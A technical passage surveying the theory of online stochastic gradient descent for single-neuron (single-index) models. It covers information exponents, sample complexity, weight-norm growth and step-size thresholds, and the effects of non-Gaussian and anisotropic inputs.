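The descent takes a number of examples proportional to d if the step size returns to a constant after the search. If the step size stays at its small search value η, the descent takes about d/η examples. For k = 3 and η of order d^(−1/2), this is about d^(3/2) examples, still a vanishing fraction of d² as d grows.

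The simulations use d = 3,000. From random starts, four runs with the activation z² used 300,000 examples each, and four runs with z³ − 3z used 90 million each. Most of the examples were used before the overlap became visible, and the runs left the equator at different times. The growth law explains some of this spread. For k = 3, the search time is proportional to 1/m₀, so without noise a start with a fifth of the typical overlap would take five times as long. The 90 million examples equal 10d², close to the rough estimate of 12.7d² above.

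When they started students with the same two activations from an overlap of 0.5, both converged to w* quickly and stayed near the gradient-flow curve in runs of 1.5 million examples. They also trained students with the activations z³, z² and z³ − 3z (exponents 1, 2 and 3) on the same inputs, again with 90 million examples. The time to find w* differed greatly between these activations.

### A student with a different activation

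If the student's activation has Hermite coefficients vⱼ and the teacher's has uⱼ, the average loss is a constant minus Σ uⱼvⱼmʲ. If any product uⱼvⱼ is negative, training may stop short of w*. Ben Arous and colleagues work out the case of a teacher with only h₂ and h₄ components. With A = u₂v₂ and B = u₄v₄, the loss is a constant minus (Am² + Bm⁴).

- If A is positive and larger than −2B, the student finds w* with exponent 2.
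- If A = 1 and B = −1, it leaves the equator just as fast, but its overlap stops at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, where the loss is lowest.
- If A = 0 and B is positive, the exponent rises to 4 and the count to about d³.
- If A is negative, the equator is a local minimum, and the student does not leave it in any number of steps polynomial in d.

The case A = 1, B = −1 shows that weak recovery does not guarantee a good final direction, because the search depends only on the lowest surviving term and the final direction depends on all of them.

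### Starts on the wrong side

Half of all random starts have a negative overlap, and the theorems don't cover them. For k = 1 this omission doesn't matter, because the drift is positive at m = 0 and soon carries a negative overlap through zero.

For k = 3 and the activation h₃, the drift is 3ηm², which is positive on both sides of the equator and zero on it. A student that starts at m = −0.01 moves towards the equator but slows down as it approaches, reaching only about −0.005 in the time a start at +0.01 takes to reach 0.5. Noise may then push it across, after which it can climb. Proving that this happens requires an assumption that the noise along w* is not too weak near the equator, which Ben Arous and colleagues do not make. They point out that without it, a student placed exactly at m = 0 could stay there forever. The same holds for every odd exponent from 3 upwards.

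For even k the drift has the same sign as m, so a neuron that starts with m < 0 moves towards −w*. Ben Arous and colleagues call the restriction to m ≥ 0 harmless here by symmetry. This is right when the activation is an even function such as z² or |z|, because −w* then gives the same predictions as w*. But an activation with exponent 2 need not be even. For σ = h₂ + h₃ the loss is a constant minus (m² + m³), which has a second minimum at m = −2/3, and a neuron that starts with m < 0 gets stuck there.

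A simple remedy is to train two neurons, one from w and one from −w, since at least one of them starts with m ≥ 0. Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, start all the neurons of their network in such pairs. For a single-neuron student, training a pair at most doubles the computation, and both neurons can use the same examples.

### Inputs of equal length

The identity that turns hⱼ into mʲhⱼ depends on Gaussian inputs. Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, asked how much of the picture survives without it. They replace the Hermite formula by a condition on the slope of the average loss, called local polynomial growth. It requires that, for every m above some scale b, the slope towards w* is at least

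C(1 − m)(m − b)^(k−1)

for a constant C > 0. Gaussian inputs satisfy it with b = 0 and k equal to the information exponent.

They prove that a scale of b = B/√d is enough for the search. If the student starts with m₀ ≥ 5B/√d and the gradients have suitable moments, its overlap reaches 1/2 within order d examples for k = 1, d(log d)² for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. The corresponding step sizes are constant, of order 1/log d and of order d^(−(k−2)/2), as in the derivation above. For k ≥ 3 the count has no extra logarithm, unlike the one in the Gaussian theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues. After the search they reset the step size to a constant, and the descent then takes a number of examples proportional to d.

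The condition holds for many spherically symmetric distributions, in which every direction is equally likely and only the length of x may vary. The average loss is still a function of m alone, but Gegenbauer polynomials, which are uncorrelated for a random point on the sphere, take the place of the powers mʲ. For inputs of length exactly √d, the cubic power becomes

P₃(m) = ((d + 2)m³ − 3m)/(d − 1).

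The slope of P₃ is negative for m below 1/√(d + 2), which is about 0.01 at d = 10,000. Of the random starts with positive overlap, 68 per cent lie below this value, where the drift points back towards the equator. At m = 0.02 the slope is 0.0009, compared with 0.0012 for Gaussian inputs, and the two agree closely for larger m.

Gaussian inputs avoid the dip because their lengths vary, though by only 0.7 per cent at d = 10,000. Solving the formula for m³ gives m³ = [(d − 1)/(d + 2)] P₃(m) + 3m/(d + 2), and the linear term cancels the first term's negative slope at m = 0. The linear term comes entirely from the variation in length, so rescaling every input to the same length, a common step in data preparation, removes it.

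For a general spherically symmetric distribution, Bruna and colleagues expand the link function in the polynomials that are uncorrelated under the distribution of a single projection of x. The degree s of the first non-zero term acts as the information exponent. If the derivative of the link function and the length of x have finite fourth moments, local polynomial growth holds for m above 2√(s/d). Their theorem gives the order of growth as s − 1, but it is s by their own definition, because the slope of a degree-s polynomial grows as m^(s−1). An increasing link function has s = 1 for every such distribution.

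The probability that a random start's overlap with the hidden direction exceeds a fixed multiple of 1/√d does not depend on d, but it can be minute. The largest root of P₃ is about 1.73/√d, so the theorem on the search requires an initial overlap above 8.7/√d, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The slope of P₃ is already positive above 1/√d, so far more starts can succeed than the theorem covers.

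The full version of *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* reports experiments that trained students on inputs from the sphere, with a degree-4 Gegenbauer polynomial as the target. Random starts seldom had enough overlap m with w* to succeed, but starts at an overlap of 0.4 usually found w*. This polynomial increases with |m| only when |m| exceeds √(3/(d + 4)), and in high dimensions about eleven out of twelve random starts fall below that threshold.

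Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, avoid part of the difficulty by choosing the student. They train it with a single Gegenbauer polynomial of degree ℓ, on labels transformed to match that degree, and run online SGD on the sphere. For ℓ ≥ 3 it reaches an alignment of 1/4 after about

d^(ℓ−1)/S examples,

where S, a number of at most about 1, measures how much the label and the length of x reveal about the degree-ℓ part of the hidden direction. S may shrink as d grows, so the degree alone no longer fixes the count. If the inputs are Gaussian and the student sees only their directions, S is of order d^(−(k−ℓ)) for every ℓ ≤ k of the same parity as k, where k is the exponent after the best transformation of the labels. The two powers of d combine to d^(k−1) for each of these choices of ℓ from 3 upwards. Joshi and colleagues also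 give methods that need only about d^(k/2) examples.

### Inputs without rotational symmetry

When some directions of the input space differ from others, the average loss no longer depends on m alone. Bruna and colleagues treat this loss as a perturbation of the Gaussian loss. They measure the Wasserstein distance between each two-dimensional projection of the input distribution and a Gaussian, which is the average distance probability mass must move to turn one into the other. The slope towards w* differs from the Gaussian slope by about 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, if the largest of these distances is of order 1/√d, the inputs have light tails, and the link function is smooth enough.

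A perturbation of this size is tolerable only for k ≤ 2. At a random start the Gaussian slope is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), which is a constant for k = 1, 1/√d for k = 2 and 1/d for k = 3, where the perturbation may outweigh it. Even for k ≤ 2, the logarithm raises the starting overlap the proof needs to a constant times √(log d/d). The probability that a random start has this much overlap falls as a power of d, so the guarantee may require polynomially many restarts. Bruna and colleagues do not know whether these restarts are necessary or an artefact of the proof.

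For inputs with independent non-Gaussian coordinates, Bruna and colleagues bound the error by a constant times √(Σwᵢ⁴) + √(Σw*ᵢ⁴). Each term is about 1/√d when the vector's length is spread over all coordinates, and of constant size when a few coordinates dominate. A random start is spread out, and they conjecture that for k = 2 the student stays spread out for the d(log d)² steps of the search. Gheissari and Jagannath have since come close in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*. Their result on the distribution of the student's projections covers εd log d steps for a small ε, just short of the search time, as long as the weights stay bounded.

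The magnified overlap √d·m depends on more than the mean and variance of the input coordinates. The proof uses the link function (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z), which has exponent 2, and coordinates with a non-zero third moment. The projection w·x then differs from a Gaussian by an amount of order 1/√d, which gives the magnified overlap a constant extra push at the equator that Gaussian inputs do not produce.

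In experiments, Bruna and colleagues compared Gaussian inputs with inputs whose coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed with variance 1. For the link function ½(h₂ − h₃ − h₄ + h₅), which has exponent 2 and is not monotone, students reliably found w* with both kinds of input. For h₃, which has exponent 3, students converged quickly with Gaussian inputs but often failed to leave the equator with uniform ones.

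The fourth moment of the coordinates accounts for this. A uniform coordinate with variance 1 has fourth moment 1.8 instead of the Gaussian's 3. For weights spread over all coordinates, this changes the slope for h₃ from 3m² to about 3m² − 1.8/d, so the drift points the wrong way for m below 0.77/√d, which covers 56 per cent of random starts with positive overlap. The exponent-2 link function contains h₃ with coefficient −½, so its correction is a quarter as large, about −0.45/d. Its slope at a typical random start is about 0.5/√d, so at d = 10,000 the correction is less than 1 per cent of the slope, too little to have a visible effect.

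## When do the weights of other neurons grow without limit?

Without the length reset of spherical SGD, only the training dynamics can keep the squared length q bounded. Under the squared loss, when the student's outputs are too large, its errors shorten the weights in proportion to the step size η, while noise in the updates lengthens them in proportion to η², so larger steps favour growth.

### Pull against heating

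The balance is easiest to write down at a random start, for an activation with information exponent 2 or more. In the limit of large d, the overlap m then stays at 0 for any fixed rescaled time, so q equals r², the squared length of the part of w orthogonal to w*. The student's projection is z = r g, with g a standard Gaussian independent of the label. Let ȳ and v be the mean and variance of the clean labels, and s² the variance of the label noise. After an integration by parts, the equation for q becomes

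dr²/dt = −2ηP r² + η²N, with

P = E[σ′(z)² + (σ(z) − ȳ)σ″(z)],

N = E[σ′(z)²(σ(z) − ȳ)²] + (v + s²) E[σ′(z)²].

Gradient descent on the average loss shortens w at the relative rate ηP, or lengthens it if P is negative. N gives the heating and is the mean square of a, the derivative of the loss with respect to z.

In *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, Rangriz (2025) used the general limit theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues to prove that r² follows this equation in the limit. The proof requires Gaussian inputs, an activation whose first two derivatives grow at most polynomially, and label noise with a finite moment of some order above four. Rangriz omits the factor ½ from the squared loss and writes the step size as c/d, so η = 2c.

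The length r is constant only where the pull equals the heating, which means η = 2r²P/N. If η is above the largest value of 2r²P/N over all r, the heating exceeds the pull at every length, and r² grows without limit. If η is below that value, the pull is stronger at some lengths, but not necessarily at all.

The behavior at large lengths depends on how fast the activation grows. If σ(z) grows like |z|^p with p > 0, the pull term scales as r^(2p) and the heating as r^(4p−2), so the ratio of heating to pull scales as r^(2p−2).

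- For p below 1, the pull wins at large lengths, and the weights stay bounded at any step size.
- For p = 1, both terms grow like r², and the step size decides.
- For p above 1, the heating wins at large lengths, however small η is.

The absolute value σ(z) = |z|, which has exponent 2, shows the middle case. Without label noise, the equation for q gives

dr²/dt = −2η(r² − 2r/π) + η²(r² − 4r/π + 1).

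For η below 2, the r² terms add up to a negative number, so r² settles from every starting point. For η between 2 and 2.30, r² still settles if the student's initial weight vector is short enough. Above 2.30, it does not settle from any starting point. The linear neuron has no intermediate range, because the critical step size that Valeyre computed does not depend on the starting point.

### The neuron σ(z) = z²

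Fitting a squared projection is a real-valued version of phase retrieval, where the labels hide the sign of w*·x. The clean labels have mean 1 and variance 2. At m = 0 the average loss on noiseless labels is

½(3r⁴ − 2r² + 3).

Its minimum is at r² = 1/3, so gradient flow shrinks a student of length 1 to length 0.58. The loss falls from 2 to 1.33, although the student has learned nothing about w*. When a student points in a useless direction, its loss is lowest if its outputs are small but not zero, because the labels have a positive mean.

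Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, call this stage norm learning and skip it by fixing the length. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) include it in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. They find that when a student averages the outputs of p such neurons, each neuron's squared length first settles at p/(p + 2), which is 1/3 for one neuron. The loss then stays on a plateau until the overlaps with the teacher become noticeable. Their simulations with six student neurons, three teacher neurons and d = 10,000, averaged over ten runs, follow the equations closely.

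These results are for small steps. For any η, the equation is

dr²/dt = 4ηr² [1 − 3r² + η(15r⁴ − 6r² + 3 + s²)].

The term 15ηr⁴ comes from the heating and exceeds the pull when r is large, so for small η the bracket vanishes at two lengths. The shorter length is stable and the longer one is unstable. A neuron below the longer length settles at the shorter one, while a neuron above it grows without limit. The table gives both lengths for noiseless labels.

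| Step size η | Stable r² | Barrier r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.342 | 20.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.382 | 4.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.443 | 1.96 |
| 0.15 | 0.540 | 1.19 |
| 1/6 | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| 0.18 | 0.733 | 0.778 |

As η falls to zero, the stable value approaches 1/3 and the barrier grows roughly as 1/(5η). As η rises, the two approach each other and merge at r² = 0.755 when η ≈ 0.180 (Rangriz's c = (√10 − 1)/24 ≈ 0.0901). No length is stable for larger η.

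For large r the equation is close to dr²/dt = 60η²r⁶, whose solution becomes infinite in finite time. At η = 0.2, the length of a student that starts at length 1 becomes infinite at t ≈ 0.81, or after about 8,100 examples at d = 10,000. In an actual run the weights are finite after every step. But once their length is of order d^(1/4), a typical step is longer than w itself, and the length after each step is roughly proportional to the cube of the length before it.

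### Three conditions that meet at 1/6

The threshold of 0.180 applies to a student with no overlap with the teacher. Near the teacher, the local stability formula 2E[σ′²]/E[σ′⁴] gives a slightly lower threshold of 8/48 = 1/6. According to the table, the barrier also reaches r² = 1 at a step size of 1/6, so this is the limit for a student that starts at length 1 in a random direction.

This is no coincidence. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues give a formula for the largest step size at which the average squared distance to the teacher falls, which for noiseless labels and inputs of unit variance is

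η = 2E[(z − z*)a]/E[a²].

For a z² student of length 1, the numerator is 8(1 − m²) and the denominator is 48(1 − m²), so the ratio is 1/6 at every alignment, from a random direction to one very close to w*.

Between 1/6 and 0.180 the stable length in the table is only a stopping place. The overlap obeys dm/dt = 6ηm(1 − q), so it grows as long as the student is shorter than the teacher. When q reaches 1, its rate of change is

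dq/dt = 8η(6η − 1)(1 − m²),

which is positive for η above 1/6. The student passes the teacher's length, cannot come back, and diverges after a quiet period on the plateau. The limit equations for a z² neuron with noiseless labels therefore have a safe range of η < 1/6, not η < 0.180.

Label noise lowers the limits. A student that starts at length 1 needs η below 2/(12 + s²), provided s² is at most 4. The threshold for any stable length to exist is

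η = (√(40 + 15s²) − 2)/(24 + 10s²).

With noise of variance 1, half that of the clean labels, these limits are 0.154 and 0.159.

### What a barrier means when d is finite

In the limit equations, a student below the barrier stays below it. The limit theorem guarantees this only up to a fixed rescaled time, as d grows. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so at any finite d a single example can have a projection large enough to move the weights across the barrier.

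At η = 0.15 and d = 10,000, a student at the stable value r² = 0.54 needs a projection of about nine standard deviations to pass 1.19 in one step, an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. At d = 100, slightly less than five standard deviations are enough, and a run of a few million examples will include such an input. So a student that stays on the plateau long enough will eventually pass 1.19, after a time that grows very quickly with d. This is an inference, not part of Rangriz's theorem, and it assumes that the student keeps making errors. With noiseless labels, a student that reaches the teacher stops making errors, and then even an extreme input does not move it.

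Steeper activations leave much less room. For σ(z) = z³ − 3z with a teacher of the same kind,

P = 9(5r⁴ − 4r² + 1),

which is positive at every length. At m = 0, gradient flow therefore shrinks the weights all the way to zero, unlike for z², where zero weights are a local maximum of the average loss. The heating stops the shrinking at about r² = 3η. The threshold for a stable length is η ≈ 0.034, and a student of length 1 needs η below 0.0104.

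In the earlier example with this neuron at η = 0.01, one rare input raised q from 1 to 1.55. The barrier is at r² ≈ 1.02, 2 per cent above the starting value, so after such an input the neuron will most likely diverge. If it stays below the barrier, r² falls towards about 0.034 and such jumps become much rarer.

### The overlap near zero

Rangriz also derives the behaviour of the magnified overlap √d·m, which does not vanish as d grows. For a step size η that does not depend on d, it follows a stochastic equation whose average part is

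d(√d·m)/dt = −η(P − P₂) √d·m, with P₂ = E[σ″(z*)] E[σ″(z)].

P is the same quantity as in the equation for r². The pull that shortens the weights shrinks all their components alike, including the small component along w*. P₂ is the contribution of the labels, which lengthens only the component along w*. P₂ contains the degree-2 Hermite coefficient of the activation, so it is zero when the information exponent k is 3 or more.

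At a stable length, the pull has to offset the heating, which is always positive, so P must be positive. For k ≥ 3 the overlap is therefore always pulled back towards zero. It follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a restoring force proportional to the displacement. For z³ − 3z at small η, the equations give a typical alignment ρ of about 2.6/√d. This is larger than the 1/√d of a random direction, because examples with large labels cause large steps and also have large projections on w*. The alignment still shrinks to zero as d grows, so this is not weak recovery.

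For k = 2 the sign depends on the activation, the noise and the step size. The z² neuron has P − P₂ = 6(r² − 1), so everything depends on whether the stable length is above or below 1. For small steps r² is close to 1/3, and the overlap moves away from zero as exp(4ηt). Rangriz shows that it is pulled back only if both

s² > 4 and 2/(12 + s²) < η ≤ (√(40 + 15s²) − 2)/(24 + 10s²).

The noise must therefore have more than twice the variance of the clean labels, and the step size must lie in a narrow window just below the threshold. For s² = 10, the window runs from 0.0909 to 0.0950. Outside this window, if a stable length exists, a student at that length is pushed off the equator, so a search with k = 2 takes only about log d units of rescaled time.

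### No pull under the correlation loss

For the correlation loss, a = −yσ′(z), and the equation for q becomes

dq/dt = 2ηE[yσ′(z)z] + η²E[y²σ′(z)²].

At m = 0 the label and z are independent. If the labels have mean zero, the term linear in η vanishes and only the heating remains. When E[σ′²] does not depend on the length, as for a ReLU, the squared length is

q = q₀ + η²E[y²]E[σ′²]t.

For a ReLU, E[σ′²] is 1/2. With η = 1 and labels of variance 1, q grows by 1/2 per unit of time, so it goes from 1 to 4 by t = 6. After 6d examples, or 60,000 at d = 10,000, the weight vector is twice as long but has not turned towards w*. For targets with exponent 3 or more, the overlap stays near zero for much longer than this.

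When the labels have a non-zero mean ȳ, the length √q for a ReLU student changes by about 0.4ηȳ per unit of time in addition to the heating. If ȳ is positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to t instead of √t. Subtracting the mean from the labels removes this effect but not the heating.

With steeper activations, the weights grow faster as they get longer, because σ′ increases with their length. For a z² student with centred labels, E[σ′²] = 4q, so q grows exponentially as exp(4η²E[y²]t). For z³ − 3z, q becomes infinite in finite time. With labels of variance 1 and a starting length of 1, this happens at t ≈ 0.048/η², or 4.8 for η = 0.1. This divergence occurs at every step size under the correlation loss, and smaller steps only delay it. Under the squared loss, the same neuron has a stable length if η is small enough.

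The weights also keep growing after the neuron finds the right direction. For a linear student and teacher, the correlation loss gives dm/dt = η at all times, even when w points exactly along w*. The average loss has no minimum, because lengthening w in the right direction always lowers it.

### Smaller steps

Over a run of rescaled time T, heating adds about η²T times a constant to the squared length of a ReLU student's weight vector. A step size η of order 1/√T therefore keeps the length bounded. This doesn't slow the search any further, because the noise in the overlap already limits η to about 1/√T when k is 3 or more. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, T is of order 10,000 and η of order 0.01 during the search, so η²T is about 1. But if the step size returns to a constant for the descent, the growth resumes.

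Limiting the step size η to the same power of d for every exponent k does not always keep the weights bounded. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* proves a lower bound for the correlation loss that allows any η up to about d^(−1/2), whatever k is, and covers about d^(k−1) examples. Over that many examples, the heating is of order 1 for k = 3 but can be of order d for k = 4. The theorem holds without a cap on the weights because it bounds the change in the loss relative to the size of the student's outputs.

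### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty ½ν|w|² to the loss, which shortens the weights by a fraction ην/d at each step. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues include such a term in their limit equations. For the ReLU student with centred labels it gives

dq/dt = ½η²E[y²] − 2ηνq,

so q settles at ηE[y²]/(4ν). With η = 1 and labels of variance 1, a decay strength ν of 1/4 holds the length at 1.

Weight decay also shrinks the overlap, at the rate ην. At the decay strength that holds q at 1, this rate is η²E[y²]/4, which is exactly the average rate at which the length reset in spherical SGD shrinks the overlap. Near the equator, weight decay therefore has the same step-size limit as spherical SGD.

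With steep activations, weight decay no longer guarantees a bounded length. For a z² student under the correlation loss, heating and decay are both proportional to q. The weights grow exponentially if ν is below 2ηE[y²] and shrink to zero if it is above, so no value of ν makes them settle at a finite nonzero length. Under the squared loss, a decay of strength 1 raises the threshold for the z² neuron from 0.180 to 0.272. The barrier remains because heating grows like r⁶ and decay only like r².

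### Projection

Resetting the weights to a fixed length rules out divergence for any activation and either loss. But the step size still has a limit, above which the neuron stays bounded and learns nothing. For the z² neuron with the squared loss, Arnaboldi and colleagues derive

dm/dt = ηm [4(1 − 6η)(1 − m²) − 2ηs²].

The prediction agreed well with simulations at d = 3,000. From a random start, the overlap grows only if η is below 2/(12 + s²), the same limit that applies to a free student of length 1 for s² up to 4. The two conditions agree because dm/dt = 0 for a free z² student of length 1. Under projection, the overlap grows only through the reset, which stretches the weights when the pull has shortened them and shrinks them when the heating has lengthened them.

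*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) shows that projection also works for the correlation loss from a favourable start, with step sizes of the same order in d as those given earlier for the search.

With noisy labels and a constant η, a projected z² neuron does not reach w* exactly. Arnaboldi and colleagues find that its average loss, excluding label noise, settles at ηs²/(1 − 6η), which is 0.25 for η = 0.1 and s² = 1. If the neuron's length is free, the equations have a fixed point with the same loss at q = 1 and r² = ηs²/(2(1 − 6η)).

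## Does leaving the length free change how the direction is learned?

Most theorems about the search for w* reset the weights to length 1 after every step. Ben Arous and colleagues do this for simplicity, since the sphere is a bounded domain, and they assume that the length of the hidden vector is already known. They expect a similar classification by information exponent without the reset, for instance with a penalty on the length, but leave the proof to future work.

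Resetting the length hides part of the dynamics. When the length is free, the alignment ρ = m/√q rises with the overlap m and falls with the squared length q, so a neuron can gain overlap and still turn away from w*.

### The length as a divisor of the step size

Let ẑ = z/√q be the student's projection rescaled to variance 1, and let a be the derivative of the loss with respect to z, as before. Differentiating m/√q and inserting the equations for m and q gives

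dρ/dt = −(η/√q) E[a(z* − ρẑ)] − (η²/2q) E[a²] ρ.

At q = 1 this is the equation for spherical SGD. Arnaboldi and colleagues obtain the spherical equations in the same way, by adding a correction proportional to the rate at which q would change without the constraint. The last term is the alignment lost by resetting the length. A free neuron loses alignment at the same rate, because heating lengthens w in directions unrelated to w*.

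For a ReLU student under the correlation loss, a = −yσ′(z) depends on the sign of z but not on its size. The equation for ρ is then the spherical one with η replaced by the effective step size η/√q. This holds for every step, because w − (η/d)ax points in the same direction as w/√q − (η/(d√q))ax. The length therefore affects the direction only by dividing the step size, so a neuron of length 2 turns like a neuron of length 1 with half the step size. Under the squared loss, a contains the student's output, so the equivalence no longer holds.

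### A ReLU neuron with bounded labels

In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) prove that vanilla SGD finds the hidden direction in this setting. The student is a ReLU neuron trained with the correlation loss. The labels y = f(z*) have mean 0 and lie between −1 and 1. The student starts in a random direction with positive alignment m₀, and its length is at most of the same order as the teacher's.

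When the input variances are equal, their theorem gives the following step sizes and sample counts, up to constants. Here ε must tend to zero as d grows, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. The last two columns use d = 10,000, m₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

| Exponent k | Step size η | Examples | η in the example | Examples in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε² | d/ε² | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | ε²/log(1/m₀) | d log²(1/m₀)/ε² | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁷ |
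| 4 | ε²m₀² | d/(ε²m₀⁴) | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁴ |

After that many examples, the alignment exceeds a fixed constant with probability tending to 1. For general k ≥ 3, the step size is ε²m₀^(k−2) and the number of examples is d/(ε²m₀^(2k−4)), which is d^(k−1)/ε² at a typical start. These counts match the counts for fixed-length weights, except that 1/ε² replaces some of the logarithms.

One assumption restricts the theorem more than its statement suggests. For small ρ, the average gradient has to push the neuron towards w* with a strength of at least a constant times ρ^(k−1). The Hermite expansion of the ReLU contains only degrees 0, 1 and the even numbers, so the condition fails for every odd k from 3 upwards. Braun and colleagues illustrate the condition with even Hermite polynomials. They also assume that the labels lie between −1 and 1 and have variance 1, so every label must equal +1 or −1. An example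 with k = 2 is a label of +1 when |z*| exceeds 0.674 and −1 otherwise. The proof uses the bound but not the exact variance, and Braun and colleagues expect it to extend to link functions that grow polynomially.

### Signal and orthogonal parts

The proof splits w into its part along w* and the part orthogonal to it. For equal input variances, integration by parts shows that the average step is a combination of just two vectors:

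E[yσ′(z)x] = E[f′(z*)σ′(z)] w* + E[f(z*)σ″(z)] w.

Near the equator, the coefficient of w* in the average gradient is of order ρ^(k−1), and the coefficient of w is smaller by a further factor of ρ. The average gradient therefore increases the signal part faster than it changes the orthogonal part. Until ρ reaches a small constant, the average steps together change the length by less than half its starting value, so the overlap follows the same growth law as on the sphere, with different constants.

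It remains to control the noise. In all three cases the step size equals ε/√t, where t is the rescaled length of the run. Since |y| ≤ 1, each example adds at most about η²/d to the squared length, so the whole run adds at most

η²t = ε².

With the values in the table, this is 0.01 for every k. Braun and colleagues use Doob's maximal inequality to turn the average into a bound on the whole path. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accumulated random part of the weight vector never becomes longer than ε/√δ.

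As in the previous section, the bound on the length doesn't restrict η further, because the noise in the overlap already limits η to about 1/√t.

The argument stops when the alignment reaches a small constant. After that, the push along w* is no longer weak, and the length grows together with the overlap. Braun and colleagues sketch the descent phase under this approximation and say that it has not yet been made rigorous.

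### Unequal variances and the effective dimension

The theorem also covers Gaussian inputs with a general covariance matrix Q. Scale the inputs so that the largest variance is 1, and assume that the variance along w* is of constant order. The alignment is now the correlation between z and z*, and the effective dimension

d_eff = (sum of all variances) / (variance along w*)

takes the place of d. For k ≥ 3 the raw step η/d is ε²m₀^(k−2)/d_eff and the count is d_eff/(ε²m₀^(2k−4)). A typical start has m₀ of order 1/√d_eff or more, so about d_eff^(k−1)/ε² examples are enough. If a few directions carry most of the variance, this number can be smaller than d.

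Suppose d = 1,000 and the variance along w* is seven times the variance in every other direction. Then d_eff is 144, and a typical starting alignment is 0.083 instead of 0.032. For k = 2, the value of the formula in the table falls by a factor of about 13. Braun and colleagues simulated this case with the labels z*² − 1, 40,000 examples and η = 0.02, and the student learned much faster than with equal variances. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because the labels are unbounded. Noise heating had almost no effect, adding about 0.016 to q in the equal-variance run.

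A second simulation compared vanilla SGD with a spherical version that used the exact Q, and the two behaved similarly. In another, with labels equal to the sign of z*, Braun and colleagues increased the step size during training and reported faster convergence. But the printed rule multiplies the step size by 1.000001 per example, which increases it by less than 1 per cent over 8,000 examples. That is too little for a visible speed-up, so the printed values are probably not the ones they used.

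They also prove a lower bound for algorithms that use the labels only through noisy averages of y times a function of x. This bound also depends on the spread of the variances, but its exponent on the dimension grows more slowly with k than the exponent in the theorem, so a gap remains between the two.

### A fixed length can block the search

The spherical method can fail when the inputs have unequal variances. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a ReLU student that follows spherical gradient flow on the average squared loss, which corresponds to unlimited data and has no noise. The inputs have a variance R times as large along w* as in every other direction. For exponents k above 2 and mean-zero labels, the alignment never exceeds a constant times 1/√d, with probability at least 0.99 over the random start, even though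 the inputs themselves point to w*. This holds for every R from a constant above 1 up to order d^((k−2)/(k−1)), which is about 460 for k = 4 and d = 10,000.

The cause is the term ½ŷ² in the squared loss. With equal variances its average is the same for all directions of w. Here a student of length 1 has a projection of variance (1 + (R − 1)m²)/R, and for a ReLU the average of ½ŷ² is a quarter of that. It grows with m, so minimising it pushes the student back to the equator with a force of

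(R − 1)m/(2R).

When R = 7, d = 10,000 and m = 0.01, and the labels are proportional to the fourth Hermite polynomial with the sign that suits a ReLU, the force towards the equator is 0.0043. The force towards w* is 0.000006, about 700 times weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that the flow aligns, but only for R of order d or larger, because the problem is then almost one-dimensional.

Their remedy is to divide the projection w·x by its standard deviation before applying the activation, much as batch normalisation does. The average of ŷ² is then constant and the repulsive force disappears. If the flow also multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the estimated covariance, it needs about d·m₀^(−2(k−1)) examples, which it reuses throughout training. For k = 4 and R = √d, with the enlarged direction along w*, this is d^2.5, compared with d⁴ from the same kind of analysis for equal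 variances. Without the inverse covariance, the count is d^3.5. Braun and colleagues describe their own bound as weaker in general, but the printed formulas give a smaller count. In this example, d_eff is about √d and vanilla SGD needs about d^1.5 examples.

Braun and colleagues contrast the success of vanilla SGD with this failure. However, the two studies also differ in the loss, which matters more than the treatment of the length. The correlation loss has no ½ŷ² term, and under it a spherical student on the same inputs moves towards w* from any small positive overlap. Under the squared loss, the obstacle remains even when the length is free. The average of ½ŷ² for a free ReLU student is ¼ w·Qw, and descending it shrinks each component of w at a rate proportional to the input variance in that direction. The component along w* shrinks R times as fast as the others, so this term turns the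 student away from w* whether or not its length is reset.

### A free length can also block it

The opposite failure occurs when the weights shrink. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, train a single neuron to remove noise from its inputs, the task diffusion models learn in order to generate images. The inputs are standard Gaussian except along one hidden direction, where a random sign shifts them while the variance stays 1. Only fourth-order statistics reveal this direction, so the exponent is 4, and spherical SGD finds the direction with slightly more than d³ examples.

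Without the length constraint, the average gradient gains a component along w itself. For several common activations, including −tanh, this component is negative, and Bardone and colleagues prove that the length and the overlap then both decay towards zero without exceeding their starting values. The same happens with the activation that can represent the best possible denoiser exactly.

For a smooth activation, a pull that shrinks w slows the search for the hidden direction, even though it does not itself turn w. The force towards that direction is proportional to m³, so halving the weights divides the force by 8 and the rate of turning by 4. Replacing −tanh(z) by −tanh(10z)/10 reverses the sign of the pull. Bardone and colleagues trace one of the shrinking terms to the squared loss and note that the correlation loss lacks it, while another comes from the denoising task. In their experiments,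 wide two-layer networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, found the direction even with activations for which the single neuron gets stuck, but a narrow network stayed at zero.

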